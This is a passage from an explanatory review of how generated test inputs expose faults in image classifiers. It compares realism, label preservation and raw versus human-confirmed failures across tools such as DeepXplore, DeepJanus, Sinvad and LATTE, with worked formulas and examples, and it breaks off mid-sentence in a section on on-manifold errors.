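# Realism and failure-finding power in generated test inputs for machine learning classifiers

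## What counts as a realistic input, a correct label and a failure

Test input generation is a form of software testing in which a program produces new inputs for a trained machine learning model and keeps those that the model gets wrong. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. The model being tested is called the classifier under test, and the program that makes the images is called a generator. Researchers long ranked generators mainly by the number of errors they found. More recent studies also ask people to look at the images, because an error on an unrecognisable image gives a developer nothing to fix. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) describes a conflict between making images plausible to a person and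 making them varied enough to expose faults. Whether these aims conflict depends largely on how failure is defined.

### Why a fixed test set is not enough

A developer normally splits a labelled dataset, trains the classifier on one part and reports its accuracy on a part held back. The held-back images come from the same collection as the training images, so they share its gaps. If the collection contains only street scenes at noon, the test doesn't measure accuracy at dusk. In *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) attribute a fatal autopilot accident to lighting unlike that in the training data.

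Collecting more photographs helps, but a large, representative and correctly labelled set is often unaffordable or unavailable, as Riccio and Tonella observed in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022). A good classifier also makes few errors to study. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) list an accuracy of 99.46% for their classifier of handwritten digits, or about 54 errors in 10,000 images.

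A generator creates the hard cases instead. It usually starts from a seed, an input that the classifier gets right, and alters it until the prediction changes.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is any means of telling a right output from a wrong one. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the oracle problem as the difficulty of doing this for a given input. Where no automatic method exists, a person has to judge the output. The label that someone gave a held-back test image serves as its oracle, but a newly generated image has no such label. Companies can buy labels from outside firms, but *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that this is expensive, and there can be many images to label. The search that Maryam and colleagues ran could render 250 rounds of 25 images for a single seed.

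Generators that create a new image by altering an existing one, called the seed, give the new image the seed's label. If the seed was a 9 and the change was small, the new image counts as a 9, and any other prediction counts as an error.

Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, wrote this assumption out for vision-language models, which take a picture and a text together and can, for example, answer questions about the picture. Let *s*₀ be the seed, *s* the altered input, *A*(*s*) the set of correct answers for *s*, and *M*(*s*) the model's output. Then:

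*A*(*s*) = *A*(*s*₀) ⟹ *M*(*s*) ∈ *A*(*s*₀)

The alteration alone doesn't show whether an altered input is still valid and has the same correct answer. Duan and colleagues therefore treat an unexpected output as a candidate failure, and confirm it only after checking that the input is valid, the correct answer has not changed and the output is wrong. In their tests, another vision-language model did the checking and confirmed 81.7% of candidates. Human labels on a sample of these confirmations agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of them, depending on the task.

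### Realism, validity and label preservation

A conventional program can reject a meaningless input. For example, a square-root routine can raise an error when it receives a negative number. But an image classifier accepts any array of pixels of the right shape, and an animal classifier will label a picture of a car as an animal. Riccio and Tonella therefore rely on human judgement and count an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input also preserves its label if the person's label is the one intended for it, usually the label of its seed. Realism is how much an input looks like one the classifier could receive in actual use. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered photograph of a dog, which may look wildly unrealistic and still be obviously an animal.

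Handwritten digits make the differences plain. Suppose three altered images all began as a 9, and the classifier now outputs 4 for each.

- One shows a 9 with a slightly open loop. Anyone can read it, the label holds, and the classifier is wrong.
- In another the loop has opened so far that people read a 4. The image is valid, it may look exactly like something a person would write, and the classifier is right. Only the inherited label is wrong.
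- The last is a meaningless blot. No digit would be a correct answer, so the output 4 is not a mistake that a developer could learn from.

A generator that compares predictions with inherited labels counts all three as successes. Maryam and colleagues open their study with a real example of such a trio. Another, awkward case is an intended 9 that people read as a 7 and the classifier labels a 4. The classifier has made a genuine mistake, but the usual count discards the image because it fails label preservation.

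A generator can also produce many valid inputs that no longer match the seed's label. Riccio and Tonella ran Sinvad, a generator that perturbs the numerical codes that represent images, against a classifier of photographed house numbers. People judged 90% of the resulting images valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the seed's digit.

Researchers use "valid" and "realistic" in different ways. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, describe invalid inputs as ones that do not accurately reflect real-world scenarios, which makes realism part of validity. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, measure the two separately. Their assessors rate realism from 1 to 5 and then say whether the intended object is present, and the share who answer "unsure" is used to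 measure ambiguity. Yet Weissl and colleagues also say that cartoon-like images are arguably not valid tests even when the object is identifiable. A cartoon dog that is valid under Riccio and Tonella's definition is therefore arguably invalid under theirs. In what follows, validity means recognisability, so an unrealistic image can be valid.

Studies also calculate the percentage of valid images differently. Riccio and Tonella, and later Maryam and colleagues, showed each image to two crowd workers, who picked a class or an option such as "not a handwritten digit". Both studies counted an image as neither valid nor invalid if the workers disagreed about its validity. Riccio and Tonella excluded these images from the total, whereas Maryam and colleagues divided by all misclassified images, so each disagreement lowered their percentage. A difference of a few percentage points between the two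 studies may therefore come only from the calculation.

Programs can stand in for human assessors. Most of these automated validators estimate how closely an image resembles the training data, not whether a person can recognise it. People accepted 81% of the digits produced by DeepXplore, a generator that changes lighting and adds patches to the pixels, but both validators that Riccio and Tonella tried accepted 35%. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a validator on human verdicts instead. It agreed with people on 98.0% of handwritten digits, 85.9% of house numbers and 96.1% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. People had judged about 96% of the handwritten digits valid, however, so a program that approved every digit would have agreed with them almost as often. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model of late 2025 that received only a written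 definition of validity, agreed with people on 78.2% of the same digits, well below the 96% that approving everything would have achieved. An image that passes any of these validators may still have changed class, because they check only validity.

### How latent codes become images

Small edits to pixels keep an image close to its seed. Many generators instead edit a latent code, a list of numbers from which a generative model produces an image. A slight change to the code can alter slant, pose or colour all at once, and can also turn one digit into another.

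A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a probability distribution over latent codes, with a mean and a variance for each dimension. The decoder reconstructs the image from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Training minimises the difference between the original and the reconstruction, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a reference, usually the standard normal distribution. The random draw and the divergence term keep the latent space smooth, so that neighbouring codes decode to similar images. To make a test, the tester encodes an image with a known label, perturbs its code and decodes the result. Complex images lose quality in this process. When Maryam and colleagues generated 100 images of teddy bears with their autoencoder,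 the classifier recognised only 14 of them, even before any search for errors began.

A generative adversarial network starts from a random vector. One network turns the vector into an image, while a second, the discriminator, receives real and artificial images and learns to separate them; each trains against the other. The images are often more realistic than an autoencoder's, though training is unstable and can collapse onto a narrow range of pictures. Conditional versions also take the desired class as an input, and this supplies an intended label for an image that has no labelled photograph behind it. The StyleGAN family first maps the random vector to an intermediate code *w*, which permits truncation, a pull towards the average code *w̄*:

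*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*), with 0 < ψ ≤ 1

At ψ = 1 nothing changes. Lower values usually give more typical images and less variety, so a tester can use ψ as a rough control on realism.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, a program adds random noise to an image step by step until almost nothing else remains, and the model learns to reverse the steps. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this in a compressed space, and a decoder turns the final code into an image. A text prompt naming the class guides the process, and a setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the image follows the prompt. The tester perturbs the starting code and keeps the prompt, which again supplies the intended label but doesn't guarantee that the image matches it. The repeated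 steps make generation slow, and Maryam and colleagues needed about 961 milliseconds for each handwritten digit with a diffusion model, compared with 0.7 milliseconds with an adversarial network.

### Raw and confirmed failures

A raw failure is a generated input whose predicted class differs from its intended label, counted before anyone checks the input. A confirmed failure is a raw failure that people judge valid and label-preserving.

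Suppose a generator produces 200 images, and the classifier assigns 80 of them to an unintended class. People recognise something from the task's list of classes in 50 of the 80, and 30 of those 50 still show the intended class. The raw failure rate is 80/200, or 40%. The confirmed failure rate is 30/200, or 15%, and 37.5% of the raw failures (30/80) are confirmed. A paper could also truthfully report 60% label preservation, which is 30 of the 50 valid images and makes the same tool look better. Riccio and Tonella and the 2024 benchmark both use that denominator.

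Changing what is counted can reverse a ranking. Maryam and colleagues tested a house-number classifier with three generative models, using the same search procedure and 100 starting codes for each. The results below are for the larger of two step sizes for altering the codes.

| Generative model | Seeds classified correctly | Raw failures | Judged valid | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
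| Variational autoencoder | 66 | 66 | 26 | 8 |
| Adversarial network | 84 | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| Diffusion model | 95 | 95 | 22 | 4 |

The diffusion model produced the most raw failures but the fewest confirmed ones, so a tester who looked only at the raw count would have picked the worst of the three tools for this job. It led on raw failures because it had more usable seeds, and nearly every seed led to a raw failure whichever model produced it. The human check changed the ranking, confirming 4% of the diffusion model's raw failures and 18% of the adversarial network's. These confirmed counts are small, at four and fifteen images, and the order differs on other datasets.

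The question about realism therefore has to name its count. Does greater realism lower the number of raw failures, of confirmed failures, or both? Write *R* for the raw failures, *v* for the share of them that are valid and *p* for the share of valid ones that keep their label. The number of confirmed failures is then

*C* = *R* × *v* × *p*

In the invented example, the number of confirmed failures is 80 × 0.625 × 0.6 = 30. Suppose a change to the generator makes its images more realistic but cuts the raw failures from 80 to 60 out of the same 200 images. If more than half of the 60 are confirmed, the tester has more confirmed failures than before. If the confirmed share stays at 37.5%, the tester has only 22 or 23. Greater realism also may not raise both shares, since a generator that turns 9s into well-written 4s has a high *v* but a low *p*.

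The comparison also needs a fixed budget. It matters whether this is set in images or hours, because diffusion models are much slower.

Realism and failure-finding power need not conflict for a single image. Merabishvili and colleagues show a picture that people could not accept as its intended class at ψ = 1, although the classifier assigned it that class. At ψ = 0.55, people accepted it and the classifier got it wrong. Merabishvili and colleagues chose this picture as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. The most likely place to find more is among hard boundary samples, which are inputs with a determinable label that lie close to the border between two classes.

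## How search-based generators produce failing inputs

An accurate classifier gets most images right, so a generator that made images at random would mostly produce images that pass. Most generators search for failures instead. An image classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which outputs one confidence per class, with the confidences adding up to 1. The generator changes an image, reads these confidences and keeps the changes that bring a wrong class closer to having the highest one. Some tools change the pixels, some a drawing of the object, and some a latent code. That choice largely determines how plausible the results look and how easily they change class.

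### Editing pixels

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, tested several neural networks against one another, all of them trained for the same task. The tester supplies an unlabelled seed that every network puts in the same class *c*. DeepXplore picks one network at random, *F*ⱼ, and looks for a change that makes this network leave class *c* while the others stay. To do so it maximises

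∑ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ *f*ₙ(*x*)

Here *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is network *k*'s confidence that image *x* belongs to class *c*, and the sum runs over all networks except *j*. The last term is the output of a neuron, a computing unit inside a network, that no test has yet activated. Pei and colleagues wanted their tests to activate as many neurons as possible, much as software testers try to run as many lines of a program as possible. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms.

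DeepXplore then computes the gradient of this total, which gives, for each pixel, how the total would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It keeps the networks fixed and adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image at each step until the networks disagree. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network instead of the image.

Unrestricted steps could alter any pixel in any way, so DeepXplore modifies the gradient before applying it to keep the image physically plausible. Its lighting rule changes every pixel by the same amount, so the picture only becomes brighter or darker. Another rule confines the change to one small rectangle, as if something covered part of the lens. A third allows only darkening, in many tiny patches that imitate dirt.

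They also help keep the label correct, since they leave most of the picture unchanged. The objective adds a further safeguard by rewarding the other networks' confidence in *c*, which should fall if an edit really turned a car into something else. The safeguard is weak where all the networks make the same mistake, and a disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore for their study of invalid inputs so that it tested only one classifier, which left no other networks to provide a check on the class.

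Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, also did without the extra networks. Their tool takes the classifier's own answer for the unedited image as the label. It maximises

∑ *c*ᵢ − *c* + λ ∑ *n*ᵢ

where *c* is the confidence in the original class, the *c*ᵢ are the confidences in the strongest rivals (four by default) and the *n*ᵢ are the outputs of ten selected neurons. A tester can choose neurons that earlier tests activated often, or rarely, or that have large weights, or that sit close to their activation threshold. The program follows the gradient for three steps from each image. If an edited image activates enough new neurons and stays within a distance of 0.02 from the original, it goes onto a list for further editing. The distance combines the differences at all pixels into one number. A change of predicted class ends the work on that image and counts as a failure.

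DLFuzz relies on small edits to keep an image plausible and in its original class. As Guo and colleagues describe the procedure, however, the distance limit decides which images return to the list, and no separate check rejects a failure that exceeds it. They inspected all 366 failures from their experiments and found none that had changed class. Because DLFuzz works without labels, it also records a failure when the classifier was wrong about the original image and the edit corrects it.

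Both tools stay close to existing images and cannot reach a large part of the possible inputs. Riccio and Tonella add that such corruptions are hard to find in the field unless a camera malfunctions, and they consider pixel editing more relevant to security testing than to ordinary functional testing.

### Editing a drawing of the input

Changing the shape of a digit takes coordinated changes to many pixels. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, made these changes by editing a vector drawing of the digit. Their tool, DeepJanus, passes the image to a tracing program, which reduces it to black and white, removes specks and fits smooth outlines made of Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point, an end point and control points that determine its shape. DeepJanus picks one of these points at random, shifts it by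 a random amount between 0.01 and 0.6, and renders the drawing back into 28 by 28 pixels. If the result breaks a rule of the domain or looks identical to its parent, DeepJanus tries again.

DeepJanus evolves pairs of images. Both members of a pair begin as copies of one correctly classified seed, with one copy altered. The search is after two nearly identical images of which the classifier gets one right and the other wrong, so that the learned boundary runs between them. Let *m*(*x*) be the margin of an image, meaning the confidence in the expected class minus the highest confidence in any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. One of the two fitness functions, which the search minimises, is

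*f*₂ = *m*(*x*₁) × *m*(*x*₂) if this product is positive, and −1 otherwise

A pair of images with margins of 0.30 and 0.10 scores 0.03, the product of the two. If another edit lowers the second margin to −0.05, the product becomes negative and the pair receives −1, the best possible score. If both images are misclassified, both margins are negative and their product is positive, so the pair does not receive −1.

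The search maximises the other function, which is the pair's distance from the nearest pair already found, minus a constant times the distance between its own two members. This spreads the pairs along the boundary and keeps the members of each pair close together. DeepJanus ranks pairs on both scores with NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm that puts first the pairs that no other pair outdoes on both. It adds a pair to an archive if the pair is unlike anything already there. A pair that resembles an archived one replaces it only if its own members are closer together. The program also occasionally replaces some of its worst pairs with new ones, preferably from seeds that have yielded nothing yet. For digits, Riccio and Tonella ran 100 pairs through 4,000 generations.

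The smooth curves keep the strokes looking like handwriting, at least while the shifts are small. The search does less to keep the label correct. The failing image must resemble its partner, and the classifier must still give the partner the seed's class. But neither function measures how far the two images have moved from the seed, so they can drift together until a person would no longer read either as the original digit. In Riccio and Tonella's examples, one image that began as a 5 could pass for a 9, and another doesn't resemble any digit.

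They did not see this as a defect. In their view, a classifier whose boundary runs only through unreadable images has passed the test, because people would get those images wrong too, whereas a boundary that runs through clear 5s points to a real deficiency. Someone has to look at the images after the search to tell which is the case, so human judgement of the labels plays no part in the search itself.

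The method needs an explicit model of the input. Roads for a simulated car have one, and the program can reject a road that crosses itself. Riccio and Tonella found no workable model for complex photographs when they tried to extend DeepJanus two years later.

### Genetic search in latent space

A latent code can take the place of the drawing, and it is available wherever someone can train a generative model. Maryam and colleagues wrote one genetic search that runs unchanged on variational autoencoders, adversarial networks and diffusion models. Its fitness function is the margin from the previous section, applied to a single image:

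fitness(*x*) = σ_expected(*x*) − max σᵢ(*x*), over all classes *i* other than the expected one

where σ stands for the softmax confidence. Suppose the seed is a 9 and the classifier gives 0.62 to 9 and 0.30 to 4, with the remaining 0.08 spread over the other digits. The fitness is 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32. After a mutation the classifier gives 0.44 to 9 and 0.49 to 4, and the fitness is 0.44 − 0.49 = −0.05. Another class now comes out on top, so the program records a failure. A fitness of zero marks the learned boundary, and the search tries to push the value below it.

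The search goes through these steps:

1. The program renders the seed code as an image and classifies it. If the classifier already gets it wrong, the program drops the seed.
2. It makes 25 mutated copies of the seed code, which form the first population.
3. It renders and classifies all 25 and keeps the 10 with the lowest fitness. If the lowest value is negative, it returns that image and stops.
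4. It picks two of the 10 survivors at random, cuts both codes at the same random position, and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. From (0.5, −1.2, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.4, −0.9, 1.1, −0.3), a cut in the middle gives (0.5, −1.2, 1.1, −0.3).
5. It mutates the new code by *z*′ = *z* + δ*ε*, where *ε* is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and δ is the step size. With δ = 0.1 and *ε* = (1, −0.5, 2, 0), the code becomes (0.6, −1.25, 1.3, −0.3).
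6. It clamps the result. Any number outside the range observed during the generative model's training moves to the nearest limit, so with an upper limit of 1.2 the third number drops from 1.3 to 1.2.
7. Fifteen such offspring join the 10 survivors, and the program returns to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

The step size δ doubles if the best fitness is the same as in the previous round, and otherwise returns to its initial value. Survivors pass into the next round unchanged, so once the search is under way the best fitness should not get worse, and if it stays the same, the search has stalled.

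Maryam and colleagues set the initial step separately for each generative model. They measured the range of latent values over 1,000 seeds and divided it by 10,000 for a low setting or by 1,000 for a high one. If the values ran from −4 to 4, the two steps would be 0.0008 and 0.008. Ten stalled rounds in a row would multiply these by 1,024, to about 0.8 and 8.2, and the larger step exceeds the whole range. The published algorithm sets no upper limit on δ, so a search that starts with the low setting can still end with large jumps.

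The generative model and the clamping keep the images plausible. Maryam and colleagues concluded from preliminary experiments that the clamping was necessary. However, it limits each number in a code separately, so it can allow a code whose combination of numbers is unusual. For handwritten digits, they used autoencoder codes of 400 numbers. If the numbers follow a standard normal distribution, such codes typically lie about √400 = 20 from the origin. With limits of −4 and 4, the clamp would allow a code with every number at a limit, which lies 80 from the origin.

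How reliably a generated image stays in its intended class depends on the generative model. The autoencoder's decoder takes no class as input, so as the search changes the latent code, only the code's closeness to the seed keeps the image in its class. The other two models receive the intended class, as a label or in a prompt, every time they generate an image.

Maryam and colleagues set the diffusion model's guidance scale to 3.5 for the seeds and 1.4 during mutation. A lower value ties the image less closely to the prompt, so this would seem to weaken control over the class just when the search for an error begins. However, they give label adherence during mutation as a reason for the choice.

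### Sinvad's search around a seed

Sinvad was an earlier attempt to search the latent space of an autoencoder. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, began with hill climbing. The program adds standard normal noise to one element of the code and decodes the result. If the score improves it keeps the change, and then it moves on to the next element. The score need not involve a label at all. In one of their experiments it was

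|*S*(*x*) − *t*|

where *S* measures surprise, meaning how unusual the classifier's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training data, and *t* is the level of surprise that the tester wants. A surprising image may still get the right answer.

To make images that change class, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, used a genetic algorithm with a different score. For a seed image *x*₀ and an encoder *E*, the search minimises

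*f*(*x*) = ∞ if the predicted class is unchanged, and |*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*₀)| otherwise

Sinvad works in almost the opposite direction to the search by Maryam and colleagues, which moves gradually from the seed towards the learned boundary and stops once it is across. Sinvad scatters codes around the seed, rejects those that the classifier still puts in the seed's class, and draws the rest back towards the seed. A candidate at distance 0.5 from the seed with an unchanged prediction scores infinity. If two candidates change the prediction, one at distance 6.1 and the other at 3.4, the nearer one is preferred. The program also resets randomly chosen elements to the seed's values, which helps to isolate the ones that matter for the error. Since every unchanged prediction scores the same, the score cannot guide the search to the boundary, and the search depends on the initial noise to place some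 codes beyond it.

The decoder keeps the images plausible. Only the pull towards the seed protects the label, and even the nearest code that changes the prediction may decode to a different digit. Kang and colleagues (2020) describe the images they want as ones whose category is unclear even to humans, so they were not trying to prevent this.

They defend this aim in the later paper by arguing that a search that can alter any pixel will find ways to fool a classifier without changing what the picture shows, while a search confined to realistic images can confuse the classifier only by making the picture itself ambiguous. This argument holds only if the classifier does well on realistic images. If it has a real weakness there, the latent space may also contain clear images that it misclassifies, and the fitness function does not distinguish them from ambiguous ones.

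Sinvad refers to more than one procedure. Riccio and Tonella describe a search guided either by surprise or by the classifier's output confidences. For ImageNet, they replaced the autoencoder with a large generative adversarial network. Different studies may therefore report Sinvad results from rather different searches.

### Moving towards another class

Random noise has no preferred direction, so many of the changes it makes to an input don't bring the classifier closer to predicting another class. Two newer tools use an example from another class to set the direction of the changes.

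Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, built Mimicry on a conditional StyleGAN. The program draws an intermediate code *w*₀ for the class to be tested, renders it, and draws again if the classifier gets the image wrong. It then looks up the classifier's second choice. If the image shows a car and the runner-up is truck, the program draws a code *w*_g for a truck and mixes the two:

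*w*′ = κ*w*₀ + (1 − κ)*w*_g

The intermediate code has several layers, and κ holds a separate weight for each. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers mostly control overall shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour. Weights near 1 in the early layers and lower weights in the late ones would produce an image with the car's shape and the truck's colours.

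A genetic optimiser adjusts the weights, starting from random values. Its main objective compares the confidence in the original class, *p*₁, with the confidence in the rival, *p*₂:

|*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

Mimicry minimizes a score that falls as the classifier's confidences in the correct class and a rival class get closer. Confidences of 0.62 and 0.30 give about 0.35, and 0.44 and 0.49 give about 0.05. The score is the same whichever class has the higher confidence, so Mimicry's outputs include correctly classified images as well as failures. A second objective rewards mixing weights that differ from earlier ones. The rival class may change during the search if the boundary with another class turns out to be closer.

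Both codes produce good images on their own, and the StyleGAN's training makes it likely that mixtures of them do too. However, nothing ensures that a mixture keeps its original label. Weißl and colleagues want ambiguous predictions "without restrictions on the input differences". A repainted car that the classifier can't tell from a truck would be a useful test, but an image of a car with half a truck's bodywork may have no single correct label. The main objective gives both images the same score if the classifier's confidences are the same.

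Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, removed the feedback loop altogether. Their tool, LATTE, uses a variant of the autoencoder in which the decoder works from a fixed list of learned vectors, the codebook. LATTE encodes the seed, picks another class at random, picks an image from that class and encodes it as well. This second code is the anchor. The program divides the line from seed to anchor into ten equal parts and takes a single step of *E* parts, which amounts to

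*z*_mut = *z*_seed + (*E*/10)(*z*_anchor − *z*_seed)

It then replaces each vector in the result with the nearest one in the codebook (quantisation) and decodes. For example, using single numbers instead of vectors, a seed value of 2.0, an anchor value of −1.0 and the default *E* = 3 give 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1. If the nearest codebook entry were 1.2, the decoder would receive 1.2. If the step is very short, the nearest entry may still be the seed's own, in which case that part of the image doesn't change.

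Each pair of seed and anchor yields one image. Duan and colleagues used 10,000 pairs for each seed in their tests of single classifiers. Because no image depends on the classifier's output for an earlier one, the program can render and classify images in large batches.

Quantisation helps keep the images plausible because the decoder learned to use each part of the code, though the combination may be new. Moving the seed towards the anchor pushes the classifier towards an error, and only keeping the step short protects the seed's label. Duan and colleagues observed that beyond *E* = 5 the images increasingly resemble the anchor. But *E* is a proportion, so the same setting moves the seed further when the anchor is more distant. LATTE counts any changed prediction as a failure, though Duan and colleagues treat such a change as a sign of unstable decisions, not as definite proof that the classifier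 misread the image.

### Searching without the true label

None of these objectives includes the class that a person would give the finished image. In the fitness function of Maryam and colleagues, the expected class is the seed's class, which the program fixes before the first edit. Imagine that a search from a 9 produces these two candidates in the same round:

| Candidate | A person reads | Confidence in 9 | Confidence in 4 | Fitness |
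|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.44 | 0.49 | −0.05 |
| B | 4 | 0.01 | 0.97 | −0.96 |

The classifier is wrong about A and right about B, but B has the lower fitness, so the program returns B and stops, and the tester never sees the real mistake. Changing an input until it belongs to another class is an effective way to lower the score, and it works more reliably the more accurate the classifier is. Sinvad's readable house numbers fit this pattern, since few of them still showed the seed's digit.

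Adding a term that penalises a change of true class would require a second way of recognising the digit, one that stays reliable where the classifier under test does not. This is the oracle problem again, now within the search. Distance from the seed is a poor substitute. Opening the loop of a 9 can turn it into a 4 while altering few pixels, so a strict distance limit would let it through. The same limit would reject a 9 with every stroke thickened, which is still a 9 but differs from the seed in many pixels.

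Conditioning the generative model on a class is a better safeguard, but searching for images where the classifier disagrees with the intended label undoes much of the benefit. Suppose a conditional model generates the requested digit 99% of the time, and the classifier labels 99.5% of those images correctly. When the model generates the wrong digit, suppose the classifier always identifies the digit shown. Out of 10,000 images, 100 show the wrong digit, and the classifier's label differs from the intended one for all 100. The classifier also mislabels about 50 of the other 9,900. A tester who collects every disagreement gets about 150 raw failures, two thirds of which are errors by the generative model.

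This calculation only filters images and doesn't search for them. A search that moves towards low fitness can produce an even smaller proportion of real mistakes, since it may examine thousands of images for one seed, pick the best from each round, and return the first of these that the classifier labels differently than expected. Improving the classifier also lowers the proportion. If it correctly classifies 99.9% of the correctly drawn digits, the same 10,000 images contain about 10 real mistakes among 110 disagreements.

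## Theory: why failures lie near class boundaries

The true boundary is the surface, among all possible images, where the correct class changes, and the learned boundary is where the classifier's prediction changes. Training brings the two close together but does not make them coincide. Testers look for the images that fall between them, because the classifier misclassifies those images.

According to the hard-boundary explanation, failures lie in thin strips that follow the true class boundary, between it and the classifier's decision boundary. Typical members of a class lie far from both boundaries, so a realistic generator that makes mostly typical images rarely produces an image in these strips.

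This theory is partly true by definition. The classifier's label differs from the correct one on every genuine error, so every genuine error lies, in some sense, between the classifier's boundary and the true boundary. Evidence could refute the further claim that these errors sit close to the true boundary rather than deep inside a class.

One reason to expect failures near class boundaries is that images there tend to combine features of both classes. *NatADiff* (2025), which steers a diffusion model towards the region where two classes meet, attributes ordinary test errors to contextual cues, meaning details that often accompany a class without defining it. Cues from the other class become more common as an image approaches the learned boundary. To motivate LATTE, Duan and colleagues mapped the latent codes of 8s and 9s and coloured the map by the entropy of the classifier's output, −∑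 *p*ᶜ log *p*ᶜ, which is zero when one class has all the confidence. Entropy was close to zero in the middle of each group and high between the groups, where many of the decoded images still looked plausible. The map is only an illustration, and the method used to reduce it to two dimensions doesn't preserve distances.

Entropy also measures nearness to the model's learned boundary rather than to the true boundary between classes. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) proves that a model's confidence is low only near its own decision boundaries. If the learned boundary is in the wrong place, the model can be very confident about an image on the true boundary. Weißl and colleagues also define a boundary input by equal confidences, but their diagram of the classifier's regions distinguishes borders between classes from internal borders, which surround pockets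 of error within one class. Confidences are equal on both kinds of border, but only the first kind has to be near a true boundary.

The other half of the explanation is that generators tend to produce typical images. Yamaguchi and Fukuda (2023), in *On the Limitation of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Training Datasets*, point out that each denoising step follows the gradient of the log-probability of the image. Repeated steps therefore move images towards the most probable region. The synthetic images they studied clustered there and were easier to classify than real ones. Truncation has a similar effect by design because it pulls latent codes towards the average.

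### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a single number *x* describes each image. The correct class is positive when *x* is above 0, but the classifier labels an image positive only when *x* is above 0.3. A generator asked for positive images draws *x* from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation *s*. A smaller *s* makes the images more typical.

An image is a raw failure if *x* < 0.3, and a confirmed failure if *x* also exceeds 0. Φ(*a*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *a*. With *s* = 1, the raw failure rate is Φ(−1.2) = 11.5%. This includes the Φ(−1.5) = 6.7% of images that fall below 0 and really are negative, so the confirmed failure rate is 11.5% − 6.7% = 4.8%.

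| *s* | Raw failures | Intended label right | Confirmed failures | Confirmed share of raw failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5% | 93.3% | 4.8% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 2.3% | 99.4% | 1.7% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 84% |

More typical images have more accurate labels, and a larger share of their reported failures are real, but they produce fewer real failures in total. For each confirmed failure, the tester generates about 21 images and checks 2.4 reported failures at *s* = 1, compared with about 146 images and 1.2 reported failures at *s* = 0.5. The better setting depends on how expensive human judgements are relative to images.

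This result depends on modeling choices that a real generator and classifier may not match. For example, the model places the learned boundary on the positive side of the true one. If the learned boundary were at −0.3 instead, every raw failure among images meant as positive would be a wrong label, and none would be a real failure. The classifier's mistakes would then be among the negative images.

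Narrowing the distribution lowers the rate of confirmed failures only if the distribution is already narrow enough. The confirmed rate is again 4.8% at *s* = 2, and as *s* decreases, the rate rises to a peak of 5.4% at about *s* = 1.35 before it falls. A generator that starts with a very wide distribution can therefore become more realistic and produce more confirmed failures at the same time. This is one possible explanation for the gains that Merabishvili and colleagues saw from moderate truncation.

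A third choice is that the generator samples at random. Suppose instead that a search starts at 1.5 and moves down in steps smaller than 0.3 until the prediction changes. It must stop between 0 and 0.3, so every search ends in a real failure, however typical the starting image was. With steps of 1, it would move to 0.5 and then to −0.5, where the label is wrong. Here, step size matters more than the realism of the seeds.

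Finally, the model uses one number to represent both how unusual an image is and how close it is to the border. An image far below the mean is therefore both unusual and close to the border, but real images can be unusual in many ways that don't bring them closer to another class.

### Errors that stay on the data manifold

Theory about adversarial examples, slightly altered images that cause errors, helps explain whether a classifier can fail on realistic images at all. A small image of a digit has 784 grey values, and very few combinations of them look like a digit. Researchers think of these combinations as a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. If all errors lay off this surface, a generator that produced only realistic images would find none of them.

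In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this on a task where they knew the manifold exactly. They generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. One attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the altered images that fooled the classifier, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, which means the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

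Their other attack altered the latent values behind a letter and rendered it again, so the result stayed on the manifold. Such errors existed, though they were significantly harder to find. Stutz and colleagues counted an altered image *x̃* with original label *y* as an on-manifold error only if

*f*(*x̃*) ≠ *y* and *p*(*y* | *x̃*) > *p*(*y*′ | *x̃*) for every other class *y*′

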